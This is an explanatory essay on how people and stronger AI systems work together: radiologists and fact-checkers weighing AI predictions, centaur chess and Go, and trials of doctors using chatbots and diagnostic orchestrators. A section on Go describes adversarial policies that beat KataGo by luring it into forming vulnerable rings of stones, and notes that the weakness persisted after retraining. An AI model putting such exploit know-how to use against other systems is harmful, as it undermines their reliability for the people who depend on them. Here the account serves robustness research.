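The AI's predictions made little difference on average because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologist had been unsure, and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that a condition was absent.

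To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources. They worked with odds, so that a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and fitted the equation

log odds with AI = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × log odds without AI

An ideal reasoner would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own judgment. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4, so a radiologist who started at 50% would have moved to 59% instead of 80%.

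This first error wastes good advice, but it can't make anyone worse off, since the estimate still moves in the right direction. The harm came from a second error: the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This form of the correlation neglect described earlier can move an estimate in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist puts one patient's probability at 50%, then sees that the AI's prediction is 30%. That is three times the usual rate, so if she treats it as separate evidence, she will raise her estimate. But the same shadow on the X-ray raised both figures, and she has already taken it into account. If the AI usually predicts well above 30% for patients she puts at 50%, she should lower her estimate. The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was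 between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if the radiologist treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. The last column shows how far access to the AI actually moved the radiologists' estimates relative to the specialists' standard.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change with AI |
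|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This doesn't fit the simpler explanation that they fear missing a disease and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them. However, the researchers did not register their model of belief in advance, and the AI dates from 2019, so a newer system might lead to different mistakes.

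Other experts can reach the same result for a different reason. In an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring describes an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone. Their main error was greatly overestimating the accuracy of their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own information about right and undervalued the AI's. Telling people to trust the AI more would therefore address the radiologists' first error but not the fact-checkers' main one, and it might make the radiologists' second error worse.

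### Why explanations and confidence scores often fail

The AI gave both groups of experts a probability for every case, so they could see how confident it was. To use that probability well, they also needed to know how good their own judgment was and how much of the AI's evidence they had already seen, neither of which a confidence score contains. A score also helps only if it is lower when the AI is wrong, and the experiment on detecting deception showed that this is not always true.

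People can use an explanation to catch a mistake only if they can check it, and checking may take as much work as solving the problem. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a reason for every answer, and participants accepted most of the right answers and most of the wrong ones. The experiment had no version without reasons, so it doesn't show how much the reasons influenced participants.

Suppose the program marks a return as faulty because two figures on the third page don't add up. The auditor can check that in seconds. If the reason given is that the return resembles past frauds, she has nothing to check, and the explanation may increase her trust whether or not the verdict is right. This may be part of why explanations made no difference on average across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis.

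### What helps?

One common proposal is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The evidence suggests that this makes them more likely to keep both their good judgments and their bad ones. In Campagner and colleagues' four studies with a stronger AI, doctors diagnosed first and mostly kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed, whether they were right or wrong. In Shi and colleagues' study, participants saw the AI's suggestions before answering. Where the AI was wrong, they gave far fewer correct answers than people working alone. The tasks and people differed greatly between the studies, so this comparison is only weak evidence that answering first makes people more stubborn.

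A separate first reading did not eliminate the radiologists' errors either. Those in the third design read every case unaided before they saw the AI's predictions, and their readings are part of the data that revealed both errors. Reading every case twice would also roughly double the work, and readings in that design took about two and a half minutes each.

An easier approach is to slow people down. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) cites an experiment on measures that force people to think, such as making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. These measures reduced reliance on wrong predictions. To know whether the delay is worthwhile, an office would also have to check how often it leads people to reject correct predictions.

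In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92%, compared with 88%), so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious.

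The improvement is less impressive compared with what these people could do alone. Pay and feedback raised their unaided score from 42% to 64%, but their score on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong rose only from 31% to 46%. A wrong chatbot therefore lowered their score by about 19 points with pay and feedback, compared with about 12 without. These gaps are rough estimates because the unaided scores come from only one puzzle per person. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

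Outside pressure seems to help less. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and afterwards returned to normal. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more without noticeably improving their decisions.

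Moehring suggests two other remedies to Krass. One is to train people to combine probabilities from several sources. The other is to train the AI to concentrate on evidence that people tend to miss, so that its predictions would be closer to independent of theirs. Such an AI might be less accurate by itself, so an office would need to test whether working together made up for that.

An office could also find out whose overrides improve decisions. Seniority is a poor guide. Experience did not distinguish the better bail judges, and later research cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Radiologists with a realistic view of their own accuracy benefited most. The tax office could record each override, the reason for it and the eventual outcome, and after a year or two it might see which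 auditors tend to improve on the program. It would also need to audit some accepted returns at random, since otherwise it would rarely discover the faulty ones that an auditor had let through.

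## What happened in chess and Go once machines were stronger?

Chess players have worked with stronger machines for decades, and they get the feedback that the tax office lacks. Every game has a clear result and a full record of moves that later programs can check. In the 2000s, people working with chess programs, or engines, seem to have played slightly better than engines alone. As the engines improved, this advantage shrank until it no longer showed reliably in tournament results.

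### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch in May 1997. He then proposed Advanced Chess, in which each player consults an engine but chooses every move. At the first event, in León in June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3. Kasparov later recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without engines a month earlier. The engines may have removed much of his advantage by catching both players' tactical mistakes, though six games are too few to be sure.

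In freestyle chess, entrants can use any mixture of people and engines, or let an engine play alone. Two amateurs with three computers won a freestyle tournament in June 2005, beating teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Steven Cramton had a rating of 1685 and Zackary Stephen 1398. On the Elo scale, which chess uses for ratings, a player rated *D* points below an opponent should average

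1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. Without a computer, Cramton could have expected about one point from a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

Four days earlier, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had tentatively concluded that the strongest player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. The amateurs' win suggests that skill with an engine mattered a lot in 2005. One tournament can't show how much, although people often cite this one as proof that such skill matters more than skill at chess.

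Engines playing alone had mixed results in Freestyle tournaments. In 2005, the two Hydra machines, which had 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Two years later, a 32-processor machine won the 112-player qualifying stage of another event in the series (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*), but came sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who programmed one of the leading engines, won that final working with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

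In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by engines alone from the same years, using a 2013 engine to check the moves. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the checking engine's move, but just under half when ranked by average error per move. The comparison may be unfair to the freestyle players, because many of the best engine-only performances came from matches with more thinking time. It supports a small human contribution in those years, but not a decisive one.

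### Did engines overtake the teams by 2017?

The evidence that engines alone had overtaken human-engine teams by about 2017 is weaker than the popularity of this claim suggests.

In 2014 the teams still seemed to be ahead. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports on a 30-player tournament after 18 of its 29 rounds. In games against engines playing alone, the teams won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, a score of 56%. If each side were equally likely to win a decisive game, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The teams also played White, which moves first, more often. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% with equal numbers of each. That is an advantage of roughly 30 rating points, which a faster computer might also have provided. One engine with powerful hardware scored exactly 50% against the teams.

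The team Intagrand won the 2014 Freestyle Battle (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). But Ozymandias, a participant, pointed out in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* that missed games and mistakes that changed results had affected the standings, and that placing high required beating the weakest entrants repeatedly.

The 2017 claim rests largely on one tournament with $20,000 in prizes. An engine called Zor won, and the best-placed team came third. That team's player, under the name Thomas A. Anderson, wrote in the forum thread *$20,000 ICUC* that only a tie-break had left him third, and complained that it had counted a result against someone who withdrew after the first round. Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, put the draw rate at 89% and described wins caused by lost connections and mouse slips. With so few decisive games, a few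 such accidents could change the order at the top.

The participants disagreed about what the result meant. Ozymandias thought a team still played better than an engine but called the difference negligible. Patrik Schoupal, a leading freestyle player, thought people could no longer suggest anything the engines hadn't already found. These are informed opinions, but none of the players ran a controlled test with the same engine and hardware on both sides.

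It is safer to conclude that by 2017 people added too little to the machines' play to measure. The machines made so few mistakes a person could correct that even a careful person would hardly improve the results, and a careless one would make them worse.

Correspondence chess gives people much more time. In the world championship final that ended in October 2022, players had 50 days for every ten moves and could use engines. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, 119 of the 136 games were draws. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and a commenter in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* found that some of his losses had ended in even positions, so he may have had reasons other than chess for losing. Without his games, only 4 of 120 were decisive. By contrast, between 26% and 41% of games were draws in each of the first three championships, according to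 figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

The winner, Jon Edwards, argues in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that people still matter. He describes a piece sacrifice that the engine rated as good only after he had forced it to examine the position. He also rejects the idea that anyone running Stockfish, the leading free engine, on a laptop could draw with the top players, and challenges those who believe it to try. His examples show that a person could find moves the engine had at first undervalued. But the championship has no official engine-only entrants, so its results don't show whether the AI alone, left running for as long, would have done equally well.

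### What the human partner contributed

The person rarely calculated better than the engine. Nickel lists other ways the person could help, such as deciding how to spend the available time, examining critical lines more deeply, comparing programs, and choosing between moves that an engine rated equal.

One of the 2014 games shows how directing the search could help. Black had a queen check that led to a winning attack, but several engines rated it as a draw because it relied on a rook sacrifice whose benefit came only about ten moves later. Black trusted the engines and missed the win. In a test after the game, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rate the check even slightly above the other moves. When the tester entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

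Players' accounts suggest how each contribution lost its value, although nobody measured them separately.

| What the person did | What reduced the need for it |
|---|---|
| Chose between engines that disagreed | Stronger engines made the choice matter less, and programs can now make it |
| Directed the search towards neglected moves | Better engines and faster computers found more of them unaided |
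| Made long-term plans | Engines got better at judging positions |
| Prepared openings | Programs built and corrected large opening books |
| Guided the endgame | Databases gave the correct result for positions with few pieces |

According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human in a "centaur," as players call a human-engine team, usually chose which engine to follow. That choice became interesting again once engines worked on different principles, but a program now makes it.

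Human help with long-term plans stayed useful for longer. In the 2017 thread, Thomas Zipproth, who built an automated opening book, recalled noticing about a year and a half earlier that more calculation could solve nearly every difficult position. The exceptions were very closed positions, some misjudged endgames, and fortresses, in which the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, starting with only the rules. It defeated a champion program in each game, which showed that a system could learn to judge positions without human chess knowledge.

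### What Go players learned from the machines

According to ChessBase, Go was harder for computers because programmers had long failed to turn its strategy into formulas. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, in March 2016. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake and later admired.

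Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied whether such moves changed how people played. They used a superhuman program to evaluate 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, comparing the winning chances after each move with those after the program's own choice. Professionals made markedly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also left familiar sequences more often, and their new moves became more likely to be good.

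The program judged the play, so players would score well partly by copying openings it rated highly. The timing also doesn't prove that studying AI caused the whole improvement. Still, professionals had studied Go intensively for decades, so a large change in the years after AlphaGo is good evidence that they learned something from AI.

Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas directly. They searched its internal activity for patterns that influenced its play. They discarded patterns that human games already contained, and kept only those that another AI could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then went through three stages:

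1. They chose moves in positions that illustrated the remaining ideas.
2. They studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions.
3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same ideas.

All four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often in the third stage than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. This is encouraging but preliminary, because each saw only a few dozen positions and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's answers. People in both studies got better at playing alone, which is valuable to them but doesn't show that they could improve AlphaZero's moves.

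### Superhuman programs with a gross weakness

Lee won the fourth game of his match after playing an unexpected move that AlphaGo answered badly. Researchers later found a much more reliable way to make a superhuman program lose.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker was not especially good at Go. It won by drawing KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and could still win when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without computer help during the games.

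KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from these attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the improved versions against retrained attackers. One attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added more of these positions to the training in February 2024, but another retrained attacker won 56% of its games against the May version, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rates suggest that the training made attacks harder, but it did not remove the weakness. According to the paper, people can easily handle the ring shapes correctly.

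KataGo's average strength is therefore a poor guide to its worst mistakes. The ring hardly ever appears in ordinary games, so the weakness barely affects KataGo's rating, but an opponent who knows about it can produce the ring in game after game. The tax office could have the same problem. A program that is right on 99% of past returns might always accept one rare kind of false claim, and dishonest taxpayers who discovered this would start making it. The auditors might then improve on a much stronger program by checking only for that pattern. But they would first have to know about it, and the Go researchers found KataGo's weakness only by training a program to look for one.

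### Engines built for weaker partners

The strongest engine may not be the best partner for a weaker player. It may create a position in which only one difficult move avoids disaster, and the weaker player may not find it.

Hamade and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested how well strong chess engines play with weaker partners in two kinds of team chess. In one, a random draw before each move decided whether the engine or its partner would play. In the other, one partner chose which type of piece to move and the other chose the move. The researchers built engines that took the weaker partner's likely mistakes into account. Teams with these engines beat teams with a standard top engine, even though the new engines were weaker when playing alone. The weaker partners were programs trained to imitate human players, so the experiment still needs to be repeated with people.

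*Modeling the Centaur* also used Maia, a program that imitates people, and paired it with the much stronger engine Leela. At each turn, a selector chose between their moves. An ideal selector could have made the pair considerably stronger than Leela alone. A selector that relied on chess expertise achieved only a small part of this gain, while one that learned by trial and error achieved more. Knowing the game well was apparently not enough to tell when the weaker player's move was better. Most of the deferral rules described earlier failed because of the same difficulty.

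Both projects depend on the weaker partner having to play some of the moves, or on a selector having some use for that partner's moves. If the only goal is to win and the rules allow it, the team has to do better than the simpler option of letting the stronger engine play every move.

### What doesn't carry over from games

People have used chess to argue for lasting partnerships between people and machines, and also for letting medical AI work without doctors. In 2018, avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* relayed the pseudonymous writer Gwern's prediction that in any useful combination of person and machine, the person would become a liability within ten years. A commenter objected that games with limited options and full information are a poor guide to other human work. Gwern replied that those who had used human-engine teams to predict lasting partnerships should not have generalised from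 chess either. The objection weakens both Gwern's prediction and the prediction of lasting partnerships.

An engine has the full board position, so its human partner has no private facts to add, unlike the auditor who knows about the restaurant fire. The rules of chess also stay the same, while a new tax law can suddenly make what a program has learned misleading. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because a computer can apply the rules and score the result immediately. A tax program can't file millions of trial returns and learn the correct treatment of each.

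Chess players also agree on what counts as winning, whereas a tax office has to decide how to weigh a missed fraud against a false accusation.

Because of these differences, people outside games can contribute more, and perhaps for longer, but it is also harder to notice when they stop helping. Freestyle players had results from hundreds of games and still argued about whether they were helping, and a tax office gets far less feedback.

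## What does medicine show about doctors working with stronger AI?

In principle, a doctor is a more useful partner for a stronger AI than a chess player is, because she can examine the patient and may know something the AI doesn't, whereas a chess player sees the same board as the engine. Medical experiments rarely test this, because most give the doctor and the AI the same written case. On written cases, recent AI systems usually diagnose better than doctors. Doctors who consult an AI do better than doctors who don't in some trials and no better in others, but in the main trials they have not beaten the AI working alone.

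### Emergency patients on paper

In April 2026, *Science* published a study comparing o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, with two experienced hospital doctors. The model and the doctors worked from the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 79 patients, describes the method.

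The researchers picked patients at random from those whom the hospital had admitted during a two-week period. They took the text in each record at three points: when a nurse judged how urgent the case was (triage), after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and the two doctors read the same text and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors, who had worked out the true diagnosis from the full record, graded the lists without knowing who had written them. A list counted as correct if it included the true diagnosis or something very close. Mint reports the figures from the final paper:

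| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, while the two doctors were right about 42 and 38. The nine-patient lead over the better doctor could be due to chance, and it had shrunk to two by the time patients were admitted. Two doctors are also a very small sample, and both specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine.

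The doctors could not see, question or examine patients, or order tests. By the second stage, the record included notes on the treating doctors' examinations and reasoning, so o1's later scores depend partly on those doctors' work. In an interview for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, said that the models are good at combining information that a doctor has selected for them. He thinks they are much worse at the rest of the job, such as noticing hesitation in a patient's voice or phoning people to find out what happened.

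Diagnosis is also secondary in an emergency room. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that doctors there mostly have to decide whom to treat first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient. The study did not affect anyone's care, as Smithsonian Magazine notes. Because the hospital had admitted every patient in the study, the results don't show how often o1 would have suspected a serious illness in someone who could safely have gone home.

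### An AI that asks its own questions

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator has to gather the information itself. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions, orders tests and gives one final diagnosis. A separate language model answers from the case file, revealing a finding only when asked for it. If a test result isn't in the file, the model makes up a plausible one. Another model grades the diagnosis.

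The orchestrator is software that has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to unnecessary expense, and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the orchestrator, OpenAI's o3 model suspected that an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis after tests that would have cost $3,431. With the orchestrator, the same model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

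In this 2025 preprint, the orchestrator was right in about 80% of cases, or 85.5% with more spending on tests. The 21 generalist doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%. However, the researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. A doctor facing a baffling case would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist.

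The peer-reviewed version appeared in Science on 22 October 2026. Its doctors could use textbooks and the internet, according to Lapid in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that they scored 36.1% on the journal cases, against 83.2% for the orchestrator, so it still led by 47 points. The preprint's doctors weren't allowed to look things up, which probably explains part of the original gap, but they attempted only the 56 newest cases, so the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

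A second test used 325 records of emergency patients admitted to a hospital. The orchestrator was right on 80.3% and the doctors on 46.8%. Journals choose cases that are hard and instructive, and this result partly answers the complaint that the journal cases are too unusual.

None of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. An AI that always searches for a rare disease would do well on these cases but might do harm in an ordinary clinic, where most headaches have no serious cause. The simulation also provided precise answers in clinical language instead of a conversation with a patient. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right human baseline is one doctor or a hospital team of generalists and specialists. They tested only individual generalists, so the orchestrator's score doesn't show that it would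 beat the team that would normally handle such a patient.

### Doctors with a chatbot

If AI is better than doctors at diagnosing written cases, doctors who can consult it ought to improve. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this on 50 American doctors in late 2023, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave a randomly chosen half of the doctors access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT. All 50 could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites.

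The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored these answers as a percentage.

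The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had written and refined. Its estimated lead over the doctors without AI was 16 points, but the interval was wide, from 2 to 30, because there were only six cases.

These scores are not rates of correct diagnosis. A missing answer earned no points, so a doctor in a hurry could lose points for evidence she knew about but didn't write down. GPT-4 can easily fill in every box, which may explain some of its lead. Goh and colleagues also warn against concluding that AI should diagnose without a doctor, since doctors had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case.

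A second trial, later published in Nature Medicine, tested how well doctors decide what to do for a patient rather than how well they diagnose. According to its preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors worked on five cases with or without GPT-4. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* gives the example of a large mass in a patient's lung. A doctor could order a biopsy now, wait, or take more images first, and the best choice depends partly on whether the patient tends to miss appointments. This time the doctors with GPT-4 did better than those without it and matched GPT-4 working alone.

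In the third trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, the researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions so that the doctors didn't have to work out how to use it. GPT-4 analysed the case first in one group, and the doctor did in the other. The system then listed where GPT-4 and the doctor agreed and disagreed, criticised both views, and invited the doctor to discuss them. Cohen reports the results for 70 doctors, published in npj Digital Medicine.

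| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management decisions | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Structured diagnosis, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Structured diagnosis, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The first two rows are medians and the last two are averages. The management figures come from Brodeur and colleagues, who reused that trial's cases. In the structured trial, the differences between AI alone and doctors using AI were small enough to be due to chance.

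Brodeur and colleagues also gave the management cases to o1-preview, an early version of o1, which scored 86% (89% in the final paper). Different doctors graded these answers, using the same scoring guides. The chatbot that the assisted doctors had matched scored less than half as much as o1-preview, which was released within a year of the trial. Doctors working with o1-preview might have matched it too, but the comparison didn't include any.

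### Why did the results differ?

Goh and colleagues suggest that their doctors didn't know how to prompt GPT-4 well. A fifth of those with access had never used it before, and they received little or no training. The structured trial fits this explanation. It used a version of the same model and a similar scoring method, but the researchers wrote the instructions. The doctors with AI came much closer to the AI's own score.

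Doctors may also have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who gave their own assessment first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the original trial tested none of these explanations, so they remain hypotheses.

The structured trial also found that doctors influenced the AI. When the doctor went first, GPT-4 often repeated her ideas, even though the researchers had told it to reason independently. In a later check of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, but only 3% when it went first. Because an AI that repeats the doctor's ideas is not much use as a check on them, a hospital that wants doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's should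 probably also keep the doctor's answer from the AI.

GPT-4 was still useful when it went second. After doctors saw its analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. That is augmentation, but their overall average remained slightly below the AI's.

The size of the AI's lead may matter too. GPT-4 outscored the unassisted doctors by 18 points in the first diagnosis trial but by only 8 in the management trial, so the assisted doctors had a smaller gap to close in the management trial. Doctors may also find it easier to use AI advice on management, because they can add the chatbot's suggestion to their own plan, whereas adopting its diagnosis may mean giving up their own.

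However, better design doesn't always help. *Yesil Science's AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy (2026)* summarises the ALLIANCE trial, reported in a September 2026 preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. In the trial, 82 doctors at seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with either Prof. Valmed, a certified system built to support diagnosis, or ordinary search tools. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search tools.

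Doctors with Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others. Yesil Science presents this as a danger, because the doctors also trusted the system too readily and were overconfident. But if the accuracy is the same, finishing in less than half the time benefits a busy clinic. The results don't include a score for the software alone, so we can't tell whether the doctors ignored good advice or the software offered little more than a search engine.

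### The argument for letting AI work alone

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Its opening is on Khosla Ventures' page *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. Emanuel and his co-authors reject the usual view that the best care will come from doctors with AI, and that AI alone will be a cheap substitute. Their argument has four steps:

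1. AI already equals or beats doctors at five mental tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Its lead will probably grow, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. A doctor who supervises the AI to correct its mistakes is therefore likely to make its performance worse.
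4. AI alone may soon provide the best care at these five tasks. It will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives the fullest account of their evidence. For the first step, they rely mostly on simulations. Google's AMIE system took histories from actors or other simulated patients in 159 consultations. Doctors gave it favourable ratings 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. They also cite the 2025 version of Microsoft's orchestrator.

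One of their examples, a 2023 randomized trial, did involve real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But adjusting a dose to reach a measurable target is a much narrower job than managing diabetes. Overall, the evidence for the first step is strong for diagnosing written cases and weaker for the other four tasks.

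The second step is plausible. The jump from GPT-4 to o1-preview on the management cases shows how fast AI can improve, and the paper cites a loss of skill among endoscopists who had worked with AI.

The third step matters most, and its support is mixed. The evidence cited for it includes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that when the AI was stronger, people working with it did worse on average than the AI alone. But the results varied so much that a little under a third of those combinations probably did better. The evidence also includes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. As quoted in Medical Economics, the review found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone, which could mean that they tied or did worse. The claim that chess engines had overtaken human-engine teams by 2017 rests largely on one disputed tournament.

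Only the first of the three chatbot trials found that doctors using the AI did much worse than the AI alone. The other two found that they did about as well. None tested exactly what the essay warns about, a doctor checking and correcting an AI's finished decision. The doctors also had no facts that the AI didn't have, so they lacked the best reason to overrule it.

Emanuel defended the third step in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026). He argued that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find them. He is probably right at that accuracy, because a doctor could fix at most one case in 1,000. But the systems in these studies are far less accurate. The orchestrator missed about 51 of the 304 journal cases, and o1 missed 25 of the 76 emergency patients at triage. That could leave a doctor plenty to correct, depending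 on how many of those cases she would have got right, which can't be determined from the overall scores.

The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies still found doctors did as well as AI or better, and that AI can fail unpredictably when testers try to trip it up. They also note that many mental tasks are tied to physical ones, such as surgery and childbirth. epocrates adds that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulations and liability rules assume a human is supervising.

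Two of the authors would benefit if the prediction came true. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI, whose models produced several of the results above, and in Curai Health, a virtual clinic that Neal Khosla runs. These interests are a good reason to check the evidence for each step separately, though they don't refute the argument.

### What the critics replied

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has a stake in the question, insists that doctors must stay involved. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room. He also says that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

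Whyte's reply doesn't show that doctors are more accurate at the five tasks. Its stronger point is that medicine includes other work. According to the association's framework, which Southwick quotes, doctors also balance competing risks and consider each patient's preferences and goals. A test with one correct diagnosis per case doesn't measure this work. Still, AI could make the diagnosis while the patient and a doctor choose the treatment.

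The physician Sumant Ranji makes an objection that is easier to test, that studies of AI may not show whether patients get healthier if they only count diagnoses or compliance with guidelines. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he recalls that hospitals have spent decades measuring whether staff follow recommended steps, and have often found that doing better on those measures didn't improve patients' health.

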